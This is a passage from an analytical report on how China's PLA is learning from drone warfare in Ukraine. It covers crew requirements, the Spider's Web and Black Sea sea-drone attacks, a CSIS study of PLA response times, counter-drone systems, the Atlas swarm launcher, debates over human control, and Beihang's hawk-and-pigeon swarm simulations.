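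China publishes no comparable figures. *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* lists the probable signs of large-scale Chinese adoption of FPV drones: much bigger purchases, more FPV drones in exercises and publications, mass training of pilots, and new FPV companies inside existing brigades. FPV drones now appear in exercises, but there is no good public evidence of the other changes.

The Center Group's figures give a rough idea of how many crews the PLA would need. In autumn 2025 the group had about 1,700 drone crews, including scouts, and a cap of 4,000 FPV drones a day, or two to three per crew. At that rate, using a million drones in a year would take about 1,200 crews, or some 4,000 people, while using the same number in a month would take about 14,000 crews, or some 50,000 people.

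The PLA has about two million people, so it could find 50,000. But it would have to train them before the war, because a month-long war would leave little time for training once it began. The US Marines mentioned earlier needed three weeks just to learn to fly FPV drones. Crews would also have to learn to work with scouts and cope with jamming. Russian and Ukrainian crews have had years of practice at both.

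## Attacks on airfields and ships, and how fast China responded

Ukraine has also used small drones and uncrewed boats far from the front, against bombers at Russian air bases and warships in the Black Sea. These attacks probably worry the PLA more than the fighting along the front, because the PLA would need both airfields and ships to invade Taiwan. An October 2026 study tried to measure how long China took to respond to the attacks.

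### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025, small quadcopters took off from trucks near several Russian air bases and attacked the strategic bombers parked there. The trucks had carried the drones close to their targets, so the drones needed only a short range.

Ukraine's security service spent 18 months preparing the attack, according to *无人机战争* ("Drone War", 2026), a self-published book and so not a strong source. It describes 150 drones, each carrying two explosive charges, hidden in wooden containers under roofs that opened by remote control. A company in Russia hired ordinary truck drivers to deliver the containers. One driver told a colleague that he was carrying parts for prefabricated houses.

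The drones cost $500–1,000 each, so all 150 cost at most $150,000, though the trucks and 18 months of undercover work must have added a lot. The book's $7 billion damage figure is Ukraine's own estimate. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, but American officials told Reuters at the time that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Even by the American count, the loss was serious, because Russia no longer builds most of these bombers.

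The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Imposing Costs in the Indo-Pacific* reports that Chinese commentators saw the operation as evidence that an enemy can threaten air bases deep inside a country without long-range missiles. Analysts writing for Xinhua added that such attacks were becoming technically easier and drones harder to defend against. They are right about the drones, which anyone can buy. But the operation also needed a front company, smuggled explosives and agents who avoided notice for a year and a half, and cheaper drones don't make those easier to arrange.

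### Sea drones in the Black Sea

An operator steers a sea drone using a camera and a satellite link, and the drone sits so low in the water that a ship's radar may detect it late. In September 2022, one washed ashore near Sevastopol, the main base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet.

Ukraine has since sunk several Russian warships with models such as the Magura V5 and the Sea Baby, and has hit an aircraft from a sea drone. A July 2026 *PLA Daily* article by 许芳铭 mentions these successes and describes the fleet as under continuous pressure. The Jamestown Foundation cites an academic estimate that roughly half of Ukraine's sea-drone attacks up to the end of 2024 had significant military results. Several boats often take part in one attack, so the share of boats that hit something is lower. But a boat costs a few hundred thousand dollars and a warship tens or hundreds of millions, so Ukraine can afford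 to lose many boats for each hit.

The *PLA Daily* article attributes Ukraine's success partly to geography, because the Black Sea, like the Strait of Hormuz, suits short, frequent raids from a nearby coast. It also lists problems that no navy has solved. Large uncrewed boats have unreliable engines and struggle to avoid collisions in rough water. In American tests in 2025, several ran into other vessels.

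The Taiwan Strait is narrow too, though its winter seas are often rough. In an invasion, Chinese landing ships would have to cross it repeatedly, which would put them in much the same position as Russia's ships off Crimea. They might face the same Magura sea drones. Чиренко (2026), in *США тренуються використовувати українські морські дрони Magura проти Китаю*, reported in June that the United States and Japan had carried out the first Indo-Pacific test of the Magura during exercises in the Philippines.

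### Lee and Bondar's study

*Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026), a study for CSIS, is the most detailed attempt to measure how fast China has learned from the war in Ukraine. Lilly Min-Chen Lee is a non-resident fellow at a Taiwanese research institute on democracy and technology, and Kateryna Bondar works at CSIS. They analysed more than 90 Chinese-language texts published by 45 outlets between July 2022 and August 2026. The outlets ranged from the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, to the journals of China's missile, shipbuilding and aircraft corporations.

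Lee and Bondar chose five innovations from the war:

- attacks by sea drones
- fibre-optic FPV drones
- FPV drones used as interceptors
- operations like Spider's Web
- the organisation of drone units

For each one, they looked for the dates of its first use in combat, the first Chinese analysis of it, and the first public sign of PLA training or equipment that dealt with it.

Chinese analysts usually described an innovation within four months of its first use. It then generally took a year or more for the lesson to show up in training, equipment or the structure of units. Gabriel Dominguez gives the fastest case and a much slower one in *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026), an article on the study in the South China Morning Post. Dates from the previous section allow a rough estimate for fibre-optic drones:

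| Innovation | First use | First visible PLA response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations like Spider's Web | 1 June 2025 | Brigade drill against drones, mid-October 2025 | 4.5 months |
| Sea drones | Stranded boat, September 2022 | Navy drill, August 2025 | 35 months |
| Fibre-optic FPV drones | Russian use, summer 2024 | Training on state television, April 2025 | 8–10 months (estimate) |

The first two delays come from Lee and Bondar, and they differ by a factor of almost eight. The estimate for fibre-optic drones is also under a year, so "a year or more" is at best a loose average. *PLA Daily* was writing about fibre-optic drones by mid-November 2024, according to the Jamestown Foundation. That was three to five months after Russia brought them to the front, which fits the finding on analysis quite well.

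Four months is not very fast for a first article about an attack like Spider's Web, which newspapers around the world reported the next day. It is more impressive for a technical journal, where writers have to work out how an attack succeeded and what might have stopped it.

The Chinese texts call the war a "living textbook" and describe 2024 as the first year of global drone warfare. Besides tactics, they cover subjects such as the economics of mass production, ways to shorten the time between finding and hitting a target, and large swarms. Dominguez describes China's effort to learn from the war as the most systematic by any outside country.

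### Why defensive lessons reached equipment first

Lee and Bondar found that China turned lessons about defence into new equipment faster than other lessons. Many of the Chinese writers studied the war from the defender's side. Designers of air defences and harbour barriers saw the raids on Russian airfields and ports as examples of what could happen to China. Some of them publish in journals owned by the corporations that would build the defences, so the organisation that publishes an article about a threat may also make the equipment to counter it.

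To invade Taiwan, the PLA would have to gather ships in ports and aircraft at coastal bases, where they would be exposed to the kinds of attack Ukraine has carried out. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) thinks China is emphasising counter-drone weapons mainly because American and Taiwanese plans for defending the island rely heavily on cheap, mobile drones. One American concept, known as "hellscape", would fill the Taiwan Strait with them.

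Defences against drones are also easier to add to an existing army. A truck with a gun or a laser can join an air-defence unit that already has radars, crews and a chain of command. Using FPV drones on the scale that Russia and Ukraine do would take much bigger changes.

Part of the difference may come from what China chooses to show. Companies display counter-drone weapons at arms fairs because they want to export them, and China can present a laser that shoots down drones as harmless to its neighbours. It has less reason to show a new method for attacking Taiwanese airfields. Lee and Bondar report that the PLA is studying how drones could support an offensive, and how cheap ones could do disproportionate damage to troops gathered in one place. Any equipment for this may not have been shown publicly.

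### China's counter-drone exercises and weapons

In a PLA exercise in summer 2024, counter-drone measures stopped only 40% of the incoming drones, according to The Cipher Brief, which attributes the figure to Defense One. Ukraine stopped 82% of the drones Russia launched at night in November 2026, but the two figures aren't really comparable. Many of Russia's drones fly for hours past one defence after another, and it isn't clear what kinds of drone the PLA faced or how many weapons it used.

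A defence that stops 40% can still be useful as one layer of several. If each layer stops 40% of the drones that reach it, regardless of what the other layers do, then *n* layers stop this share of the total:

1 − 0.6ⁿ

Two layers of defence stop 64% of drones, three stop 78% and four stop 87%. In practice, the layers miss some of the same drones. Adding more jammers, for example, doesn't help against fibre-optic drones.

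The state-owned company NORINCO has developed Bullet Curtain, a gun system that fires rapid, overlapping volleys at groups of drones and reloads quickly. The Institute for the Study of War suggests that China invested in it partly because jamming had become less effective in Ukraine. Chinese companies have also shown combined gun-and-missile systems, lasers and microwave weapons like the Hurricane 3000. Militarnyi's *CSIS* (2026) attributes the lasers and microwave weapons to lessons from Ukraine. It is hard to know how many of these weapons the PLA has bought.

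**Defending ships.** China's navy held its first known drill against sea drones in August 2025, in which the drones pursued missile boats. In April 2026, frigates from the Eastern Theatre Command, which is responsible for the area facing Taiwan, fired live ammunition at uncrewed boats.

The army is also preparing for this threat. A six-part state media documentary marking the PLA's 99th anniversary in August 2026 included footage of armed army drones attacking uncrewed boats, according to a USNI News report cited by the Taiwanese site Newtalk (2026). Such drones could help a landing fleet, because from overhead they may detect a low boat long before a ship's radar does. But they would have to survive Taiwan's air defences, and the footage comes from a film made to celebrate the PLA.

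None of these accounts gives the number of boats that attacked at once or the number that got through. A frigate that sinks one boat in daylight may not be able to stop six that arrive together at night. The 40% figure from 2024 is secondhand, but it is therefore still the most useful public result, because it records a failure.

### Whether the delays measure learning

In mid-October 2025, a PLA brigade practised repelling a drone attack, with more than 20 drone operators taking part. Lee and Bondar connect this drill to Ukraine's Spider's Web operation, but the link is an inference, since the reports on Chinese state television never mentioned Ukraine.

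The connection is plausible, and Militarnyi describes the drill as practice against similar infiltrations. But the PLA was already practising against drones in 2024, so it might have held a drill that autumn anyway. If state television showed a counter-drone drill every three months, one would follow every event in Ukraine within three months, whether or not the PLA was responding to it. The evidence would be much stronger if the attacking drones had come out of trucks, or if the brigade had been guarding parked aircraft.

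The delays also depend on which event the count starts from. The stranded boat of September 2022 hadn't damaged anything. Ukraine sank the Russian missile boat Ivanovets with sea drones in February 2024, and the Chinese drill, which also involved missile boats, came 18 months later. If that sinking convinced the PLA navy to act, the navy responded in about half the time that Lee and Bondar's figure suggests.

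For the airfield attacks, however, moving the starting point makes China's response look slower. Ukraine first attacked Russian bomber bases with long-range drones in December 2022. The October 2025 drill came 34 months later, almost exactly as long as the navy took to respond to sea drones. It makes sense to count from Spider's Web instead, because hiding drones in trucks was new and calls for different defences. But the drill was the PLA's fastest response only if it was about trucks and infiltration rather than drones in general.

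Public sources can also make China look slower to respond than it was. An air base commander could have ordered guards to search trucks the week after Spider's Web, or moved the bombers into shelters, without any public report of it. The date of the first Chinese analysis of an innovation is only the date of the earliest one that Lee and Bondar found. Their sample averages about two texts per outlet over four years, so earlier ones may well exist. PLA staff presumably also write unpublished reports.

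Another problem with relying on texts is that Russia can teach China directly. Defense One (2024) reported that Russia had given the PLA tactical insights from the war. Better evidence appeared in October 2026, when The Telegraph reported on Centre-2026, a Russian exercise with more than 47,000 troops from eight countries. According to InternetUA's summary of that article (2026), Russia was teaching Chinese troops how to use jet-powered drones and coordinate them with ground forces. Russia's defence ministry said the exercise used more than 500 drones, including the Geran-4 and Geran-5.

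Alessandro Arduino of RUSI told The Telegraph that the exercise showed closer cooperation between the two armies, and that earlier exercises under the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation had been much more tightly scripted. Chinese officers therefore probably heard about Russia's experience first-hand. How much Russia chose to share is less clear, since it could have demonstrated a drone without saying how often Ukraine shoots it down.

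Radio Free Europe has reported on a longer history of cooperation, citing the American research group C4ADS's study of military technology ties over the past decade. If this cooperation gave the PLA information about drones before Chinese journals wrote about them, Lee and Bondar's dates would not reflect that.

Because of these problems, the 4.5-month and 35-month figures are better evidence of when China was willing to show a response than of how fast the PLA learns. The broader pattern, that Chinese training and equipment have lagged behind Chinese journals, is more convincing, because writing an article is much quicker than changing an army.

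### New schools for drone warfare

On 30 September 2026 the PLA opened a faculty of unmanned and intelligent engineering at its Army Engineering University. Lee and Bondar list it among several new universities and programmes that focus on uncrewed systems. If the faculty offers ordinary four-year degrees, its first students will graduate in 2030. The drones they studied in their first year will probably be out of date by then, but the basics of radio, navigation and control will still apply.

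Defense One also links the war to a bigger change, the PLA's April 2024 split of its Strategic Support Force into separate forces for space, cyberspace and information support. The war had shown how much drones depend on networks that connect them with commanders and artillery, and the new information force is supposed to run such networks. But this too is an outsider's inference. The reform affected far more than drones, and the PLA may have been planning it for other reasons.

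Schools can teach officers what happened in Ukraine, but Lee and Bondar think the PLA's bigger problem is testing whether they have drawn the right conclusions, because its troops aren't under pressure from a real enemy. A Ukrainian crew that picks the wrong frequency finds out the same day, when it loses the drone. Chinese crews need an opposing force that jams them just as hard and is allowed to win. The exercise in which 60% of the drones got through suggests that the PLA sometimes allows this.

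## The Atlas launcher and the one-operator swarm tests

The PLA's interest in swarms goes back at least to 2009, the date of the earliest patent application for swarm technology with links to it, according to a US Air Force research centre cited in *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics*. An application only shows that someone had an idea, and China had a lot of catching up to do. It has tested uncrewed craft since the 1960s but has largely lagged behind the leading military powers, particularly in swarm research, according to CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025). (This CNA is an American research organisation, unrelated to the Singaporean broadcaster.)

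In 2020 China's leader, Xi Jinping, made intelligentization a major priority for the PLA, and a PLA text on strategy called it a "new military revolution". PLA writers were already discussing how AI could let one command post coordinate dozens of drones. In 2021 they identified swarms as an area where China could aim to overtake the United States, although American drones were better overall. The choice makes sense because swarms can use fairly simple aircraft, so good software and mass production could partly make up for weaker engines and sensors. By October 2024, PLA theorists were calling swarms the main form of future combat.

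### Why large numbers need software

Cheap production is a large part of the appeal of drone swarms. McCauley's *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (2026) reports that a March 2026 article in *PLA Daily* argued that swarms of small, mass-produced drones could win by quantity. The article argued that the pursuit of peak performance had made weapons too expensive to develop, build and maintain. It added that winning by quantity depends on keeping costs down and on logistics that keep units supplied with drones.

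The article used Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat in which a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. If 200 drones fight 100 identical ones, the larger side is four times as strong. It would destroy the smaller side and have about 173 drones left. The smaller side would need drones four times as effective to draw.

But the law assumes that every unit keeps shooting until the enemy destroys it, and a one-way attack drone attacks only once. If each drone has a 20% chance of destroying its target, 100 drones destroy about 20 targets and 200 destroy about 40, so doubling the number doubles the damage rather than quadrupling the strength. Numbers help more once the defenders run out of interceptors, as in the earlier example with decoys, but that effect is separate from Lanchester's law.

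Someone also has to fly all these drones. As in the earlier example of the coastal search, 96 drones without swarm software would need 96 pilots coordinating by radio. There are 4,560 pairs among 96 drones, and any pair could collide or attack the same target, which is too much to sort out in the few minutes an attack lasts. A single operator can't take over the flying either, since giving each drone five seconds of attention would take eight minutes, and by then the first one would have been on its own for most of that time. Software therefore has to handle spacing, routes and most of the division of work. (The next section covers the rules that such software can follow.)

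### Atlas and the trucks before it

On 25 March 2026 state television showed Atlas, a drone swarm system made by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). It consists of a launcher truck called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle, according to *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), CCTV+'s version of the report for foreign broadcasters. Each launcher carries 48 fixed-wing drones. One operator can control 96 drones, or two truckloads, so a full Atlas unit probably has two launchers for each command vehicle.

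The Swarm-2 truck first appeared at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. "Atlas" is the name for the truck and its support and command vehicles. The March broadcast showed for the first time how the equipment works together, from reconnaissance to a strike.

Swarm-2 also had predecessors. CNA describes a 2020 test of a truck that held 48 drones, and a launcher for 200 shown in May 2021. According to the technology site 3DTested, an earlier CETC-style truck, Swarm I, appeared at Zhuhai in 2021 and also launches 48. The truck in Chin's January 2026 article was probably Swarm I or Swarm-2. The usual load hasn't grown in six years, so any progress since 2020 must be mostly in the drones and their software, which are much harder to judge from a video.

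### From launch to attack

By the makers' account, an Atlas attack goes roughly like this:

1. **Launch.** The truck releases a drone every three seconds to keep a safe distance between them. All 48 are in the air after about 2 minutes 20 seconds. At 150 km/h, a speed chosen only for illustration, the first drone would be almost 6 km away by then, so it has to circle or fly slowly until the others catch up.
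2. **Forming up.** The drones exchange positions by radio and adjust their spacing, including when gusts push them off course.
3. **Search and division of tasks.** Scouts look for targets and share what they find. The software then decides which drones should attack, which should keep looking and which should interfere with the defences.
4. **Attack.** A strike drone locks on to its target and dives into it. The others can watch the result and send another drone if the first one missed.

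Step 3 makes this a swarm. One common method works like an auction. Suppose a scout finds a radar, and two armed drones are 2 km and 5 km away from it. Each calculates a bid from its distance and remaining battery and sends it to the other. The closer drone has the lower bid and attacks. If the defenders shoot it down, it stops transmitting, and the second drone attacks instead. CETC has not said whether Atlas works this way.

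The crew can mix different drones in one truck and choose their launch order. Scouts can go first, followed by drones that jam the enemy's radars or radios, and then armed drones. Some can carry radio relays to extend the swarm's communications, according to Army Recognition's *China's New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational*. A crew might load 8 scouts, 8 jammers and 32 armed drones. All the scouts would be airborne after 21 seconds, and the first armed drone would leave at 48 seconds.

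Every scout or jammer takes the place of an armed drone. In this example a third of the truck's load can't destroy anything, so the mix is worthwhile only if the support drones raise the success rate of the 32 armed drones by at least half. Against an enemy with few defences, the crew would do better to load more armed drones.

### What the Atlas footage shows

The test used three targets that looked alike, one of which was supposed to be a command vehicle. The CCTV+ clip shows drones leaving the truck, an operator at work, screens displaying the test range, and one drone hitting one target. In the clip, an engineer, Zhang Wei, says the swarm identified the command vehicle by itself.

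This is fairly weak evidence that the software can recognise targets, because a drone choosing at random would have picked the right vehicle one time in three. The engineers also knew the test range and the vehicles, and could have trained the software on pictures of both. A run of 20 correct choices among unfamiliar vehicles, some of them camouflaged, would be far more convincing.

The order of events is also unclear. According to the narration, Atlas found the command vehicle before opening the launcher. Something must already have been watching the targets, probably scout drones from an earlier launch, since Zhang credits the swarm with finding the vehicle.

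The clip also doesn't establish how many drones took part. At 79 seconds, it is too short to show a full launch of 48 in real time, and it ends with an animation. The accompanying script includes nothing about anyone shooting at the drones and no figures for their range, speed or price.

The swarm's appeal is its low cost, so the price of each drone matters a great deal. If each drone cost $5,000, like Ukraine's semi-autonomous Hornet, a swarm of 96 would cost $480,000. If each cost as much as a Geran-2, the swarm would cost about $3.4 million, nearly as much as a Patriot missile. The drones are unlikely to be as cheap as a $400 FPV drone, because each needs wings, a radio to communicate with the others and enough computing power to make its own decisions.

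CETC's own assessment is more cautious than the broadcast. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, summarises an article that the company's Intelligent Technology Research Institute published in September. The institute regards swarms of a single drone type as mature, and says they can recover from losses and interference. But it thinks swarms still struggle to pick out small targets in cluttered surroundings, and that engineers are still working out how swarms should adapt their tactics to an enemy who reacts. It warns against being impressed by hundreds of drones flying together.

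The institute also expects swarms that mix different types of drone to become workable only after breakthroughs in algorithms and networking. This seems to conflict with the March broadcast, which described Atlas as having drones of various sizes that complement one another. Perhaps Atlas can launch different sizes but can't yet coordinate them well. Scouts and armed drones that share an airframe would be easier to coordinate, because they fly at the same speed and turn the same way.

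These admissions are probably more reliable than the claims of success, because a seller usually has no reason to exaggerate its product's weaknesses. But CETC has a reason to stress unsolved problems in general, since it would like the government to pay for more research.

### One soldier and 200 drones

State television had made a bigger claim two months earlier, on 20 January 2026, when it reported on tests by the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university (Asia Society, 2026). Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) quotes the broadcaster as saying that one person could control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched at the same time from several vehicles. The drones came from Swarm I trucks. At 48 drones per truck, launching more than 200 takes at least five trucks.

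The claim that one soldier "can control" 200 drones is about ability. The footage that Rediff describes shows researchers watching the status of multiple drones on a screen, not one soldier commanding 200 in an attack. The number would not prove much by itself, because one person can run a light show with thousands of drones when each follows a route programmed in advance.

RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* defines swarms more loosely, as software and hardware that let one operator control several platforms. The Chinese test would meet that definition even if the drones barely cooperated. The researchers could demonstrate real coordination by removing 20 drones in mid-flight and showing the rest covering the gaps.

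The university does claim that its drones cooperate. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher there, said that each drone carries an algorithm and negotiates with the others. The drones were trained at length in simulators and real flights. Each can reportedly switch between scouting, acting as a decoy and attacking, so the operator chooses the effect and the software selects the drones to produce it (DroneXL, 2026).

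A drone's hardware limits which roles it can switch to. An armed drone with a camera can scout, and almost any drone can act as a decoy, but a scout without a warhead can't become an effective attack drone. For every drone to do all three jobs, each must carry a warhead and a decent camera, which makes the swarm more flexible but also more expensive. Russia takes the opposite approach with its $2,500 Gerberas.

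Xiang said the researchers had tested an anti-jamming algorithm under electromagnetic interference, and that jammed drones could still plan their own routes and search an area as a swarm. This is more specific than anything in the Atlas clip, but the reports don't give the strength of the jamming, the number of drones that faced it or the share that finished the search.

Drones can search an area together without a radio link if they divide it up beforehand. Suppose 40 drones have to search a zone 8 km wide, and each gets a strip 200 m across. If a jammer cuts all their links, each can still search its own strip, provided it can navigate without satellites. But if the defenders shoot one down, the others receive no signal to search its strip. If two drones detect the same truck, both may attack it.

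CETC's engineers have made an even stronger claim. In a 2026 state television video, they said that their drones could finish a mission together with "zero signal", Hosford reports. This could mean no link to the operator, no satellite navigation or no link between the drones. Working without an operator link is plausible, and working without satellite navigation is difficult but possible. Without links to one another, the drones would have to follow a plan made before launch or watch one another with cameras. Hosford thinks that similar claims from China's civilian companies make CETC's more credible. Those claims show that many Chinese engineers are working on the problem, but they are poor evidence that any of the companies can do what it says. In September, CETC's own institute still listed jamming resistance among the areas that needed breakthroughs.

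### Jiutian and other ways across the strait

Atlas launches from a truck, and its makers haven't published the range of its drones. If the drones can't cross the Taiwan Strait on their own, the PLA would have to carry them over. It might use Jiutian, a large uncrewed aircraft designed to release smaller drones in flight. Jiutian could coordinate 100 smaller drones, according to Chinese sources cited in *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics*.

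Jiutian's stated capacity to release 100 drones is the least supported of the swarm claims. The Institute for the Study of War doesn't describe any flight in which Jiutian released that many. Releasing drones from a moving aircraft is also harder than launching them from a parked truck, since each has to get clear of the aircraft's wake, steady itself and then find the others.

A carrier aircraft such as Jiutian would let the PLA use small, short-range drones, which are cheaper. But it would also be a large target, and if Taiwan's air defences shot it down before it released its drones, the PLA would lose the aircraft and all 100 drones to one missile. The PLA would therefore have to release the drones from far away, which requires longer-range drones, or wait until other weapons had damaged the air defences.

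Swarms could also be launched from ships to provide fire support for troops in amphibious landings, as an article in a Chinese journal proposed in February 2025. The article was written by staff of two PLA universities, one of them the National University of Defense Technology. Ships can carry far more drones than an aircraft can, but they are exposed to attacks like those Ukraine has carried out with sea drones.

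### What the PLA has bought

It isn't clear that the PLA has bought Atlas. *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* calls it the PLA's system, and Army Recognition treats the demonstration as a sign of operational maturity. But the truck in the footage carried CETC's logo, an engineer explained the test, and everything took place on a test range. This would fit a manufacturer showing its product to a customer.

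The PLA buys a lot of AI equipment. The AI-related contract notices that CSET studied average about 119 a month. That category is broad, though, and the total doesn't show how many of the contracts were for swarms or how large the contracts were.

CETC's institute complained in September about overlapping projects and hype, and it called for development driven by demand. This suggests that some Chinese companies are building swarms that no military unit has asked for. The institute also wants common standards so that equipment from different makers can work together. A large state-owned company like CETC would probably benefit from such standards, especially if it helped write them, but incompatible software would also make it hard for an army to combine several swarms.

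Swarm launchers also use far fewer drones than the fighting in Ukraine does. A million drones would fill almost 21,000 trucks. Even if China has a million cheap attack drones, most of them will need pilots for the foreseeable future, unless the PLA buys thousands of launchers or finds a way to add swarm software to ordinary quadcopters.

### Human control

The engineers in Hosford's account said that CETC's drones could "operate entirely on their own without human controls". The Chinese government has taken a different position in diplomacy. After Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in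 military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

The two positions are compatible if an officer only has to order the launch and mark the area to attack. People control a cruise missile in roughly this sense, since they choose its target before launching it. But a swarm may choose its own targets within the area, as Atlas reportedly did with the three vehicles.

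A stricter rule would require a person to approve every attack. An operator who spent ten seconds on each of 96 drones would need 16 minutes, during which drones flying at 150 km/h would cover 40 km. The operator could save time by approving targets rather than drones. The Atlas test had only one target, so approval would have taken seconds. But if a swarm found 30 vehicles at once, it would have to wait for the operator to check each one, or the operator would approve attacks without really looking.

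PLA writers don't seem eager to remove people from these decisions. The *PLA Daily* article on winning by quantity says humans remain critical for judging strategy, setting objectives and responding to surprises. McCauley finds the same emphasis in many other PLA articles on intelligent warfare, and thinks it could reduce the benefit the PLA gets from autonomous weapons. If the Communist Party won't let frontline officers decide for themselves, as the analysts cited by DroneXL expect, it may not trust drones to decide either. But the Party might find software easier to trust, because software has no political loyalties.

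Jamming makes it much harder to satisfy both the engineers and the diplomats. When a swarm loses contact with its operator, the drones can either continue the attack or break it off. If they break it off, an enemy can defeat the whole swarm with a good jammer. If they continue, nobody can stop them from hitting an ambulance that the software has mistaken for a command vehicle. CETC's engineers say their drones continue, so the operator would no longer control them once the signal was lost.

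## The hawk-and-pigeon simulation at Beihang University

Many Chinese engineers model the rules for swarm software on animal behaviour. The best-known example is a simulation led by Duan Haibin, a professor at Beihang University in Beijing. The simulation gave Chin's January 2026 article its online headline. Beihang has strong ties to the Chinese military, according to DroneXL.

In the simulation, the defending drones behave like hawks and the attacking drones behave like pigeons. Five hawks destroyed five pigeons in 5.3 seconds, according to Inbox.lv's *China Trains AI to Control Weapons Using the Experience of Hawks*, a summary of Chin's article. No real drones flew, although DroneXL calls the run "controlled testing", which makes it sound like a real flight. DroneXL also wrongly describes the hawks as the attackers.

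### Why engineers copy animals

Each bird in a flock reacts mainly to its neighbours, and the flock carries on if a hawk takes one. Engineers want drone swarms to work the same way. He, Chen and colleagues (2024) give birds' autonomy and robustness as the main reasons to copy them in *Development status and key technologies of cooperative control of bird-inspired UAV swarms*. Duan co-wrote the review, whose contact address is at the Army Engineering University, the PLA school that opened a drone faculty this September.

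The classic model of a flock is Boids, which the computer scientist Craig Reynolds published in 1987. Each simulated bird follows three rules: don't get too close to your neighbours, match their direction, and don't drift away from the group. Researchers have since added other animals. *Bionic Behavior Modeling Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms*, a Chinese review, describes four common models:

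- Pigeon flocks have ranks of leaders and followers, which helps a formation stay together.
- Wolves hunt in stages, with different animals doing different jobs.
- Fish close the gap when a school loses members.
- Honeybees divide up work without a central planner.

Other Chinese teams have used ants, sheep, coyotes and whales. The improvements in cooperation are theoretical so far, Inbox.lv reports.

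The animal names can be misleading. "Pigeon-inspired optimization", a favourite of Duan's group, is a mathematical procedure for searching through possible solutions, and engineers can use it on problems unrelated to flocks. The "robot wolves" that China paraded in September 2025 are armed robotic dogs, and the name doesn't mean that their software copies wolves. The manufacturer, China South Industries Group, says it is working on combining the robots with aerial swarms.

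### How the game works

The fullest academic version is *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* (2023), by Ruan and colleagues. The attackers try to reach a target, and the defenders try to catch them first. The attackers' movements follow a model of pigeons flying home as a flock, with the target roughly in the role of the pigeons' loft.

The defending drones choose targets as a hawk chooses prey, by going for the most vulnerable. Just as a hawk might pick a pigeon that has fallen behind, a defender could pick the attacker farthest from its companions or the one it can reach soonest. Each defender makes its own decisions, so the enemy can't stop the group by destroying one central computer.

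A defender wins if it can intercept the attacker before the attacker reaches its target. Suppose an attacker is 600 metres from its target and flies at 20 metres per second, so it will arrive in 30 seconds. A defender that flies at 30 metres per second and has to cover 450 metres to intercept it needs 15 seconds, so it wins. If the defender has to cover 1,200 metres, it needs 40 seconds and arrives too late. Ruan and colleagues use interception times like these to map a "victory zone" for the game.

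The simulation also models how an aircraft turns. Simple simulations treat a drone as a dot that can accelerate in any direction, but a winged drone has to bank to turn. The software converts the commands for a dot into commands for a more realistic aircraft, which makes the result somewhat more credible.

Duan's group received a patent for the hawk-and-pigeon research in April 2024, according to Inbox.lv. An earlier application, Beihang University's *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster cooperative confrontation control method* (2021), describes a larger battle over a base, with 50 drones on each side. The simulation ran on an ordinary computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. This suggests the rules need little computing power, which is useful for a cheap drone that has to run its own share of them.

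The 2021 version treats the choice of tactics as a game in the mathematical sense. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Each side has five drones. The attackers can fly in together or scatter, and the defenders can hunt as a group or spread out around the base. Each number in the table is how many attackers the defenders stop.

| | Attackers stay together | Attackers scatter |
|---|---|---|
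| **Defenders hunt as a group** | 4 | 2 |
| **Defenders spread out** | 1 | 3 |

Defenders that hunt as a group can pick off a tight formation one drone at a time, but if the attackers scatter, the group has time to catch only two. Spread-out defenders do better against scattered attackers, but if the attackers come through one gap together, only one defender is close enough to stop any of them.

Neither side has a tactic that is always best. If the defenders always hunted as a group, the attackers would scatter. The defenders would then do better to spread out, so the attackers would regroup, and so on. The solution is for each side to choose at random with the right odds, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Here the defenders should hunt as a group half the time, and the attackers should stay together a quarter of the time. The defenders then stop 2.5 attackers on average. This is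 a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing only its own odds.

Beihang University's method calculates a table of this kind for both sides and then solves for the odds. Similarly, Lei and Duan (2024), in *Decision-making of multi-UAV combat game via enhanced competitive learning pigeon-inspired optimization*, calculate the payoffs from a model of the aircraft and the tactical situation and use the pigeon-inspired procedure to search for the equilibrium.

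### What the 5.3 seconds measured

The simulated hawks took 5.3 seconds to destroy all five pigeons, but that time means little without the speeds and starting positions. If the two groups flew straight at each other at 30 metres per second, each would cover 159 m in that time, so they could have started at most about 320 m apart. In a real raid, the defenders would first spend minutes detecting the attackers, launching and flying out to meet them.

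A single winning time also doesn't show how reliable the method is. A defence that wins in 5.3 seconds but loses every third fight is worse than one that takes 20 seconds and always wins. The 2023 paper is more informative because it compares win rates and numbers of captures as well as time. The hawk-and-pigeon method beat other recent methods on all three measures, but it was compared only with other algorithms for this kind of game, not with a Ukrainian interceptor crew.

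"Destroyed" may also be an overstatement. In pursuit games, a defender usually counts as catching an attacker once it gets within a set distance, but a real interceptor has to hit its target or explode close to it. If each catch destroyed the attacker 90% of the time, the hawks would destroy all five attackers at the first attempt in only 59% of fights.

### What a simulation leaves out

To find the most vulnerable attacker, a defender has to know where all the attackers are. A simulation can supply exact positions, but a real drone has to work them out from a small camera or radar, perhaps at night or against the sun. *A Review of the Research on UAV Swarm Confrontation under Incomplete Information* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) treats this lack of full information as a central problem and practical use as a remaining challenge. At a drone conference in Beijing in July 2025, Duan said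 that Chinese researchers were trying to improve drones' perception by imitating the eyes of eagles and fruit flies.

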